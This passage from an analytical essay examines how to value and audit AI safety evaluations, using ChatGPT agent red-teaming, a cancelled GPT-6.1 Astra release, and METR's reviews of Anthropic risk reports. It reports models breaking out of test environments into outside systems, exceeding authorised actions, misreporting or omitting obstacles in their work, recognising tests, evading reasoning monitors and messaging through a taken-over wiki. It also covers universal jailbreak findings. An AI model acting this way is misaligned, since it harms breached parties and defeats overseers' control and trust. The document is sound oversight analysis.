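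Estimating u, the chance that no other check would have stopped the failure before harm, is harder. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the institute could read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and that OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers would have neither advantage. Near the end of the work, developing a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it. The company had also sent two days of its experts' traffic through its enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned every active tester. OpenAI expects that an attacker would have to keep asking for weeks or months to do serious harm, which would give the ban system time to work. This suggests that u is well below 1 for some of the 7 attacks, but not zero, because a patient attacker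 might raise fewer warnings than an expert in a hurry.

The same publication gives the number of vulnerability reports from the institute as "more than a dozen". That count covers work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 and includes faults in how OpenAI had configured its products, so adding it to the 7 would be wrong.

The 3 weaknesses FAR.AI found are findings by the definitions used here, because the card does not connect them to any change. FAR.AI also warned that ChatGPT agent's defences relied heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still judged ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

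The card also gives results for each layer of defence, but readers can't safely combine them. On the experts' difficult prompts, the model alone gave a safe reply 87.9% of the time. One filter recognised 96.0% of biology-related content, and a second recognised 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult set. Combining these rates suggests that about 2.4% of the difficult prompts would get a dangerous reply past every layer (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)). But each rate comes from a different set of examples, and the calculation is valid only if whatever gets past one layer is no more likely to get past the next, which isn't true of a universal jailbreak. Measuring the actual rate would require testing the whole system before and after each fix.

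One experiment came close to measuring harm directly. People without a background in biology took two quizzes about making dangerous biological agents, one using only search engines and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on one topic was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it, and on the other it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, but a smaller effect is still possible. The study had no group using the version without safeguards. Including one would have shown how much help the safeguards were blocking, but OpenAI would have had to give dozens of contractors a potentially dangerous model.

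### Two flaws fixed in one business day

The US testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also examined ChatGPT agent. It found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The timing differs from that of the 7 attacks that the British institute found, so the two sets of findings are better listed separately.

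OpenAI's account dates the joint work to July 2025, the month of the launch. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built, and "later red-teamed the released system", meaning that it attacked the product after customers had it. The account attributes the two flaws to "ongoing probing" but doesn't say when they were found. The order of events suggests that they were found after the release, so they should be classed as escapes and left out of any count of pre-deployment catches unless OpenAI or CAISI produces a discovery date before 17 July.

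The single business day measures how quickly OpenAI responded, not how long customers were exposed. If CAISI had reported the flaws on 29 July, for example, customers would already have been at risk for 12 days when the one-day count began.

Finding an escape before criminals do is still valuable. It lowers N, the number of uses before someone discovers the fault. Some of the credit may also belong to the early access, since CAISI learned the system's design from it. The severity grade also needs a date. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers but changed its mind after more analysis, so a grade fixed on the first day would have been far too low.

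### The newest cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its change log shows readers what the company altered after publication. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so readers can tell which results came from outside OpenAI.

The GPT-6.2 card also reports, in its opening summary, a failure that testing caught. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that the models had become easier to jailbreak than earlier ones. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting this plainly and notes that the change solved only part of the problem. A developer's report of a partial fix is more useful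 to a budget committee than a list of patches with no results.

The summary also includes unwelcome findings. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that a similar score on an alignment test now means less than it did, because results are more misleading when models recognise tests. Developers may therefore be getting better at disclosing results that are becoming harder to trust.

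Developers have also begun to publish claims about what their safeguards would have prevented. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an update before Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote that it believed, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the incident. To check such a claim, outsiders need to know how many replays were run, which versions of the model and safeguards were used, and how often the same safeguards blocked harmless work. Even if the claim is right, the credit goes to the safeguards, and it raises the question of why the models were running without them.

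### A cancelled release

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a model they cancel normally has none. The most dramatic failures that evaluations catch can therefore be the worst documented. The clearest example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in late September 2026.

The public evidence came mostly from press reports. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release Over Safety Concerns* (One News Page, 2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to use external tools despite knowing that this would be unsafe. These reports identify the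 kind of failure, the tester (OpenAI itself) and the decision to cancel the release, but they give no failure rates, so r cannot be estimated from them.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a product that it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in work without human help. But the loss was smaller than "cancelled" suggests. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a summary of the Journal's report, says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for further research. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra on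 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the missed launch, depending on the intended date in October.

Commercial timing could explain some of the decision. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a week before the news. Customers already had new models to try, so a second flagship launch in two months might have added little revenue. More releases soon followed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the card for an update dated 7 October, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series.

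Public pressure may also have led OpenAI to hold the model back. The Hugging Face break-in was two months old, and One News Page reports that OpenAI also issued an update on incidents in which its models had accessed Australian government systems. Another incident would have been very hard to defend if the model that caused it had just failed a test of whether it would stay within its authority. Even if public pressure explains the decision, the test was useful because OpenAI would not otherwise have known to hold back this model.

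OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes the decision harder to interpret, because that model too did worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting, disclosing known obstacles. So OpenAI can't simply have required a new model to report on its work at least as well as the last one. The decline may have been much smaller this time, OpenAI may have trusted its monitoring more, or the commercial case may have been stronger. Figures for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests would let outsiders choose between these explanations.

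OpenAI may have turned the failure into a regular test. The cards of 7 October and 17 November both have a section called "Blocker Deception", a name that suggests a test of whether a model is honest about what blocked its work. The GPT-6 Astra card, published before the cancellation, has no section by that name. If the test came from GPT-6.1 Astra's failure, it is part of the cancelled model's value, because it can expose the same fault in later models.

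Outside experts welcomed the cancellation but wanted more evidence. Their comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection for journalists. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news", but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Barez also pointed out that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, which is the reason to retest with new attacks. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the cancellation one small step and asked for government-led regulation.

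Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought it strange that anyone would debate whether to release it, but also noted that the information released so far did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. These comments are consistent, because a company can be right to hold back a product before anyone knows exactly how dangerous it is, even though nobody can put a defensible value on that decision until they know.

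### Restricted and delayed releases

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of cancelling it. It did so because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, so there was no fault to repair. Vetted organisations could use the model through a programme called Glasswing. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, OpenAI and Google run similar programmes, and businesses can buy only models a step behind what the laboratories have.

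This restriction costs the developer sales to everyone outside the programme. It can also help the developer, since scarcity attracts attention and a large model may be too expensive to offer to everybody at once. Futurum Group writes that the three companies reached the same conclusion independently. Their agreement is some evidence that the danger is real, but it is weaker evidence than three separate judgements would be, because the companies watch one another closely and face the same governments. The decision to restrict a model is easier to value than the decision to cancel one, because people are using the restricted model and can report what it does.

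On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying a newer model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports the reasons that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in an essay. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Without better safeguards, he said, criminals would be more likely to misuse the model, and the model would be more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. He said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied by January.

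Unlike the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, the essay identifies the weak safeguard. A reader would still need to know how often the classifiers failed, what standard they had to meet, and whether Anthropic set that standard before seeing the results. The last point matters most. If the standard came first, the delay is evidence that a test can stop a release at Anthropic. Otherwise, the company could have chosen the standard to suit a decision it had already made.

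Anthropic postponed the income from a new model and limited its own employees' use of the model, which may have slowed its research. The six weeks run into the second week of January and include the year-end holidays, when many businesses are slow to adopt new software, so the lost income may have been less than in an ordinary six weeks.

Politics could also explain the delay. The same essay called for new laws and favoured pausing training until safeguards catch up. It appeared less than a month after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI companies. Johnson also reports that Anthropic meant its pause to nudge competitors towards calling for a larger halt. A company with these aims would benefit from a delay even if its classifiers were nearly good enough. The political and safety motives are compatible, though, because a delay with no safety purpose would set competitors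 a poor example.

Anthropic also gave three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. Testers with that access could confirm what the classifiers missed in November and what they miss in January. How much the public learns depends on what the testers are free to publish.

### What a decision reveals about value

Economists often infer how much people value something from what they give up for it. Suppose a new model would bring in $300,000 a day more than the one it replaces. A six-week delay then costs $12.6 million. If safety is the only reason for the delay, the company must believe the delay will prevent losses of at least that much. If the company needed two of the six weeks anyway to install more computers, only the other four count, and the minimum falls to $8.4 million.

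The result is a lower limit on what the company thinks is at stake for itself, including lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. It includes harm to other people only to the extent that the harm affects the company or its managers care about it, so the value to society could be much higher. The value to society could also be lower, if the company delayed a harmless model out of caution or for publicity. The figure covers the whole decision, so the test should be credited with all of it only if the company would not otherwise have learned of the fault in time.

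A company might postpone a launch because the timing suits it, but convenient timing is less likely to explain a cost it pays every day. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the public product uses tools, and it describes the computing cost as significant. It would be useful for a system card to state the amount.

A company can announce the one model it cancelled and leave out others that failed similar tests and went on sale, so outsiders also need to know about those. A yearly list of failed tests and the decisions that followed would correct for this. It might show that 20 release candidates failed a test whose pass mark the company had set in advance, and that the company cancelled 1, delayed 4, released 12 after a successful retest, and released 3 with the failure unresolved. Disclosing those 3 would be embarrassing, but it would show how much a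 failed test affects the company's decisions.

### When government testers stop publishing

A government institute could publish much of what developers leave out, but this has become less likely in the United States. The government had still not published the text of its voluntary testing framework in September 2026, and by November the testing centre had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported. The centre may still be testing models and telling developers what it finds, so its work could still protect people without the public seeing evidence of it.

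When an institute doesn't publish its results, the public loses a second account of each finding. Whether the two ChatGPT agent flaws count as catches or escapes depends on when they were found, and a tester with no product to sell is a better source for that date than the developer. The public also loses a way to compare companies, because an institute can give the same test to every developer's models, whereas each developer chooses its own tests. Finally, it loses its best chance of learning about models that are never released.

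Bowen and colleagues propose a compromise in which the public accepts less detail because a government institute will see the rest. This compromise is also weaker if the institute publishes nothing, because people then can't tell whether it received the results, agreed with the developer's reading of them, or looked at them at all.

Secrecy can help testers get access. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes, internal policies and models without safeguards, and a developer might share less if it expected a government report to describe every weakness. But deep access and publication can coexist. OpenAI published the number of universal attacks and the institute's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, without revealing how any attack worked. The weakness of this arrangement is that the results appeared in the developer's own documents, where the developer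 decides what to include.

Before testing starts, an institute and a developer could agree that the institute will publish the version tested, the dates, the number and severity of its findings, and the result of the retest. It would publish these when the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, whichever comes first. The method would stay secret. The agreement should also cover models that the developer decides not to release.

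Publication would matter even more if the American centre gained the power to determine when a pause in training is warranted. Johnson reports Amodei's suggestion that new legislation could give it that power. A pause might cost a company far more than six weeks of sales, and a decision not to order one might expose the public to serious danger. Neither the company nor the public could judge the centre's decision without seeing the test results behind it.

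## How the figures get inflated, and how to check them

An evaluation team has a reason to make its catches look numerous and valuable, because next year's budget may depend on them. It can do this without lying, because the adjusted value of a catch is several estimates multiplied together, so a few generous choices have a large combined effect.

The travel company's booking fault had an adjusted value of $160,000. Suppose the team logs it three times, for flights, hotels and trains, and gives each entry the full number of bookings. That triples the value. The team then sets u, the chance that no other check would have caught the fault, at 1 instead of 0.4, which multiplies the value by 2.5. Finally, it assumes that every wrong date costs $2,000 for a ruined holiday instead of $500 for rebooking, which multiplies the value by 4. The catch appears to be worth $4.8 million (3 × 2.5 × 4 × $160,000),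 although the fix protects the same customers.

### Six kinds of inflation

| How the figure grows | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one fault into many | Several findings share a root cause, a fix and a closing date | Count root causes, and list the variants under each |
| Raising severity | More findings get the top grade, but the failures that users meet are no worse | Have graders score old and new findings together, with the dates removed |
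| Testing early checkpoints that nobody would have released | Faults vanish from later checkpoints before anyone has fixed them | Retest a later checkpoint that did not get the fix, and total early findings separately |
| Claiming what others would have caught | The teams' claims add up to more than the number of different faults, or u is always 1 | Compare all the teams' lists, and require a written reason for each value of u |
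| Counting attempts as successes | The total refers to "attacks", "submissions" or "flags" | Publish attempts, confirmed failures and working fixes as separate numbers |
| Assuming the worst outcome | One or two entries supply most of the total | Price the most credible outcome, and show the total without the largest entry |

Most of these signs can also have innocent explanations. Severity scores may rise because a more capable model fails in more dangerous ways, or because graders have started scoring the same faults higher. A committee can tell the difference by having graders rescore some of last year's findings, mixed in with the new ones and stripped of their dates. If 20 findings that averaged 2.1 out of 5 last year now average 2.9, the grading has shifted by 0.8 points, and this year's scores need to come down by that much to be comparable with last year's.

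A developer can produce almost any number of failures by testing half-trained models, but some early findings are valuable. Anthropic's tests of early versions of Claude Opus 4 helped it discover that a training dataset was missing, which ordinary further training might never have fixed. Such a finding deserves credit if it exposed a cause that would otherwise have persisted until release.

Attempts can far outnumber successes. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) offered a bounty for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions in about five weeks and gave awards to nine. Reporting 295 cases of misbehaving AI would give a figure about 33 times the number of winning examples. But nine may undercount the real failures, because the organisers wanted clear, reproducible cases and may have turned down some that were real but poorly documented.

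### Fifty-four plots

In June 2013, leaked documents revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the records of most Americans' phone calls. Officials defended this programme, and another that monitored foreigners' communications, by pointing to 54 counterterrorism cases. The intelligence agencies listed these as events in which one of the programmes had "contributed to a success story". In July Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, told colleagues that the programmes had thwarted terrorist attacks 54 times. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, agreed under questioning in the Senate that October that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States.

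The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the phone records programme. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes the Board, which Medine chaired, as an independent agency responsible for balancing counterterrorism with civil liberties. Its members could read classified material, so officials could not answer their criticism by saying the best evidence was secret.

Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records. For each one, the Board asked what the records had achieved and whether narrower methods, such as a subpoena for one suspect's calls, could have achieved the same. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In nearly all the cases, the records had added little beyond confirming what the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had learned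 independently.

The programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect in seven years. That person was not planning an attack, and the Board saw reason to believe the FBI might have found him anyway. Officials had given the programme full credit for all 12 cases, but in the value formula, u was close to zero for most of them.

In January 2014, New America, a research institute in Washington, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since the attacks of September 2001, or who had died before facing charges. The phone records had played an identifiable part in starting at most 1.8% of the investigations. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other traditional methods had started most of them.

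Figures from New America's method are harder to inflate because the programme's supporters did not choose the cases. An AI developer can copy the method by listing every serious fault it knows about, including those that users found, and recording what exposed each one first. A team that lists only the faults its own evaluations caught cannot show how often something else exposed a fault first.

The Board accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. It also saw some value in records showing that a foreign plot had no American connection, since investigators could then look elsewhere. A clean evaluation result can help a developer in much the same way, but neither is a prevented attack, so neither belongs in a count of them. The Board's verdict does not cover the other 42 cases. In a second report that July, it found the programme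 aimed at foreigners considerably more useful.

### The hundredfold rule

Software engineers have long justified early testing with a rule that a defect found late costs up to 100 times more to fix than one found early. An evaluation team might apply this rule by multiplying the cost of fixing a fault before release by 100 and claiming the difference as a saving.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the rule's origin and tested it. The rule first appeared in 1976, when programmers still used punch cards. Barry Boehm's textbook *Software Engineering Economics* made it famous in 1981 with a chart based on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. Almost every later citation the researchers followed led back to that book or Boehm's related work. Boehm's own data showed a much flatter curve for small projects.

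Repetition made the evidence look broader than it was. A 2004 paper on NASA projects included a table of earlier "studies" of the cost of errors. Menzies and colleagues checked its nine entries and found that only Boehm's rested on real project data. Four were fictitious examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. The entry with the steepest rise in cost, from 1 to 1,000, gave no source for its numbers.

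Other researchers had collected real data, but Menzies and colleagues often could not get it to check. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios of 137 and 117 for large projects without publishing the numbers behind them. In data from NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took only slightly longer to fix late in a project than early, 1.5 hours on average compared with 1.2.

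For their own test, the researchers used time logs from 171 software projects between 2006 and 2014. For each session of finding and fixing defects, they divided the time developers spent by the number of defects fixed. They then compared defects that developers removed soon after introducing them with defects that lasted into later stages. The delayed defects did not consistently or substantially take more effort, and the researchers found no significant increase in the vast majority of comparisons.

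The result does not show that late fixes are always cheap. Most of the projects were small, with a typical team of six or seven people, and all used a management method that includes careful early reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. The study stopped at delivery, so it did not measure the cost of fixing software that customers were already using. The researchers still considered the comparison with Boehm's chart fair because the chart shows most of the cost increase before delivery.

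These findings weaken the case for using one multiplier for every project. A developer can use its own figures instead, because the defect-discovery record shows when each fix was made and the team can add the hours spent on it.

The cost of a repair is also a poor measure of the harm a fault does. OpenAI took about a day to replace the over-flattering GPT-4o, but that could not undo the advice users had already received. If people can download a model, the developer may be unable to repair existing copies at all. A team should therefore report repair costs and harm separately, without treating a hundredfold multiplier as a measure of either.

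### A press account of ChatGPT agent

Figures can also grow after a developer publishes them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered the tests of ChatGPT agent the day after its launch and praised the testers for making the product safer. Several of its numbers differ from those in OpenAI's system card, as shown below.

| VentureBeat's account | OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|
| The experts submitted 110 attacks | They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe |
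| OpenAI identified and resolved "16 critical vulnerabilities" | 16 submissions exceeded internal thresholds; OpenAI patched some and ruled the others allowed |
| 16 researchers found seven universal exploits in 40 hours; later, the UK AI Security Institute found seven | The institute found all seven; the 40 hours were FAR.AI's |

The 16 submissions came to be described as vulnerabilities and then as fixes. A reader who added up the article's claims without noticing the overlap could count 33 discoveries (16 + 7 + 7 + 3, including FAR.AI's partial weaknesses). The card documents seven patched attacks and an unknown number of fixes among the 16 submissions.

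The article's closing section is also more positive than its results table. The table gives success rates of 95%, 78% and 67% against three kinds of attack on the browsing tool. The closing section repeats only the first two, leaving out the rate for attacks aimed at actively extracting a user's data.

Nothing suggests that VentureBeat meant to mislead anyone, and one of its errors lowered a figure from 179 to 110. Developers can prevent much of this confusion by printing one line that journalists can copy, such as "7 universal attacks found, 7 patched, 0 independently retested". When a budget committee gets a figure from a summary, it should ask for the original document and check what each number counts.

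### Why some findings go missing

The same organisation may also have reasons to record too little. A written finding can become evidence in a lawsuit, embarrass the company if it leaks, or damage the career of whoever caused the fault. Repenning and Sterman found that engineers at one firm hid defects from their weekly reviews, a response to this kind of pressure.

Danish air traffic control shows how much such fears can suppress reporting. Controllers who reported their own mistakes once risked punishment and press coverage. In 2001, Denmark's parliament made the reports confidential and protected people who filed them promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence. Naviair, the country's air traffic service, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. This 65-fold increase came from a change in reporting rather than a similar rise in danger. But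 the law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity may not fully explain the increase.

An AI developer that makes the same change should expect to record many more findings. A committee that treats every rise as inflation would punish people for the honest reporting it wants. It can instead check whether the new entries describe separate, reproducible faults. If most do, people have probably started reporting what they used to hide.

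Companies can also delay a report or describe an event in milder terms. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic later retracted that position, and its chief executive agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

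Lawyers have good reasons to review what a company publishes, but they shouldn't decide what testers write down. It is safest for testers to fill in the defect-discovery record before any legal review. Managers should also avoid setting targets for the number of findings, since these encourage testers to split findings to raise the count or withhold them to lower it.

### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

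The weakest check is a severity scale fixed before testing. It costs almost nothing, but the team can still interpret the definitions generously.

Someone can remove duplicates in a few hours by grouping all the teams' findings by root cause. This corrects the number of faults but not their grades or values.

Independent scorers can correct the grades. They should have no stake in the testing budget or the release date, since people who want the launch to go ahead may grade too leniently. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* illustrates the problem. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The models had reached the top of the available tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR concluded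 that the report did not adequately support its claim. The employees knew the models well and may have been right, but they worked for the company whose models they were judging.

An audit of a random sample is a stronger check because the auditor returns to the original evidence. Suppose a team lists 400 catches, and an auditor picks 30 at random and tries to reproduce each one. If the auditor can't reproduce 6 of them, about 20% of the list is probably unsound, though the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 39%. If a few entries account for most of the claimed value, the auditor should check all of those and take the random sample from the rest. The team should not know in advance which entries the auditor will choose.

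Publishing escapes beside catches is a stronger check than auditing the catches alone, because even a perfect audit cannot show what the tests missed. Suppose a team reports 20 catches and 10 serious escapes one year, then 60 catches and 10 serious escapes the next. The tests may have improved just as the models got worse, or the team may have started counting smaller faults. A reader who saw only the catches would assume that safety had tripled. Escape counts are harder to manipulate because users, journalists and outside researchers discover many of the escapes.

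The number of known escapes still depends on how hard people look. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious. The outside review therefore helped before the reviewers had read anything, because the company had to organize its records.

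Outside certification is the strongest check if the certifier can see the evidence, reject a claim and publish the rejection. The inspector general who certified Medicare's fraud savings could do all three. AI evaluators usually have less power. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies still control the terms of outside evaluation, including access, time and often publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

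*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can certify today that 7 of 9 fixes passed a retest, but not that the testing made a catastrophe 40% less likely.

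### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case into separate claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

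Because Anthropic had separated the claims, a reviewer could accept the conclusion while doubting some of the reasons for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged its evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material in the internal version of Anthropic's report, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

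If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, r × N × h is close to zero for that harm, whether or not anyone tests the model. Good evaluations can establish that the model lacks the ability, which is valuable information, but they should not be credited with preventing the catastrophe. The protection that comes from limited ability also ends when a more capable model arrives. In 2025, METR relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of sabotage risk. By November 2026, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still found the catastrophic risk from that summer's models low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

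Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its November work, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones.

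In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR openly criticised Anthropic's evidence in the October review, which weakens this objection a little. But the review can't show what a more independent reviewer would have concluded, and Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access.

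METR's reasoning applies to any developer that cites a year without disasters as proof that its tests work. Such a year, like an uneventful release, has several possible explanations, including harm that nobody noticed. Suppose a board thinks the safeguards are equally likely to work or to be useless. It also estimates a 10% chance that the model is capable of catastrophic harm, and a 30% chance that a capable model would cause it within a year if the safeguards were useless. A year without catastrophe is then certain if the safeguards work and 97% likely if they are useless (1 − 0.1 × 0.3), so it should raise the board's confidence in the safeguards only from 50% to about 51%.

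Anthropic disclosed in its report that a classifier meant to detect misuse involving chemical and biological weapons had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. If the company had judged the classifier by the absence of a known attack, the classifier would have received a perfect score throughout. A direct test, such as sending it harmless imitations of forbidden requests every week, could have exposed the gap much sooner.

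### How the methods compare

These ratings assume that a competent team applies each method and nobody outside the team checks the result. Ease of inflation is how far the team could raise the figure without saying something obviously false.

| Method | Credibility | Cost | Ease of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect-discovery record with a dated forecast | High for what testers found, moderate for whether it would have shipped | Low | Moderate: testers can exaggerate the forecast |
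| Near-miss grading | Moderate | Low with two questions, high with a full model of the system | Moderate: a team can understate the remaining barriers |
| Share of failures caught before release | Moderate | Low | High: a team can log trivial findings |
| Planted faults | High if the faults resemble real ones | Moderate to high | Moderate: a team can plant easy faults |
| Overlap between two teams | Low to moderate, because teams share blind spots | Moderate, or high if it needs a second team | Moderate: the teams can compare notes |
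| Random assignment of tests | Very high for common failures | High, and it needs many releases | Low if the team registers the plan first |
| Replay of real conversations | High for common failures, low for rare ones and determined attackers | Moderate | Low if the team registers its forecasts |
| Extrapolation to very rare failures | Low to moderate | Moderate | High: small changes to the curve move the result greatly |
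| Headline value | Low | Low | Very high |
| Adjusted value with a range | Moderate if the team has measured r and f, otherwise low | Low to moderate | High, mainly through u and the cost of each failure |
| Value inferred from a delay or cancellation | Low, because companies have other motives | Low | High: a team can claim the whole cost of the delay |
| Results before and after a fix, in a system card | Moderate, or high with an independent retest | Low | Moderate: a developer can leave out failed fixes |
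| Outside review | Moderate to high, depending on access and freedom to publish | High | Low if the developer can't choose the reviewer or edit the result |

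## Using the evidence to set an evaluation budget

A record of good catches can justify what a company has already spent on testing, but a budget pays for future testing, which may achieve much less per dollar. Testers usually find the common failures first, so extra money would go on looking for the ones they missed. If a team spent $1 million last year and its catches had an adjusted value of $5 million, another $1 million may prevent much less than another $5 million of harm.

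A committee can still use past results to estimate what a proposed test would be worth. Catches and escapes together show roughly how often a new model has a serious flaw, and trials with planted faults show what share of flaws the tests find.

### The value of information

The most the committee should pay for a test is what decision analysts call the value of information. To calculate it, the committee works out the expected cost of the best decision it could make without the test, then subtracts the expected cost if it could wait for the result and decide accordingly.

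A test has value in this sense only if at least one possible result would change a decision. If the company will release the model whatever the testers find, the test can't affect this release, although the company may learn something from it about the next one.

An evaluation that finds no failures can also change a decision. A cautious company might hold back a model it knows little about, and a clean result from a good test could give it enough confidence to launch. A list of the failures caught leaves out this benefit.

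### A worked example

A company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious flaw, which would do $200 million of harm after release. A proposed test finds 70% of such flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. Every alarm, true or false, delays the release by 50 days at $300,000 a day, for a total of $15 million. During the delay, engineers find and fully fix any real flaw. Without the test, the company would release the model.

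| Model | Test result | Chance | Cost in this case | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Alarm | 7.0% | $15 million | $1.05 million |
| Flawed | Clean | 3.0% | $200 million | $6.00 million |
| Sound | Alarm | 4.5% | $15 million | $0.68 million |
| Sound | Clean | 85.5% | Nothing | Nothing |

The last column adds up to about $7.7 million. Without the test, the expected loss is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. The test is therefore worth about $12.3 million before subtracting its cost.

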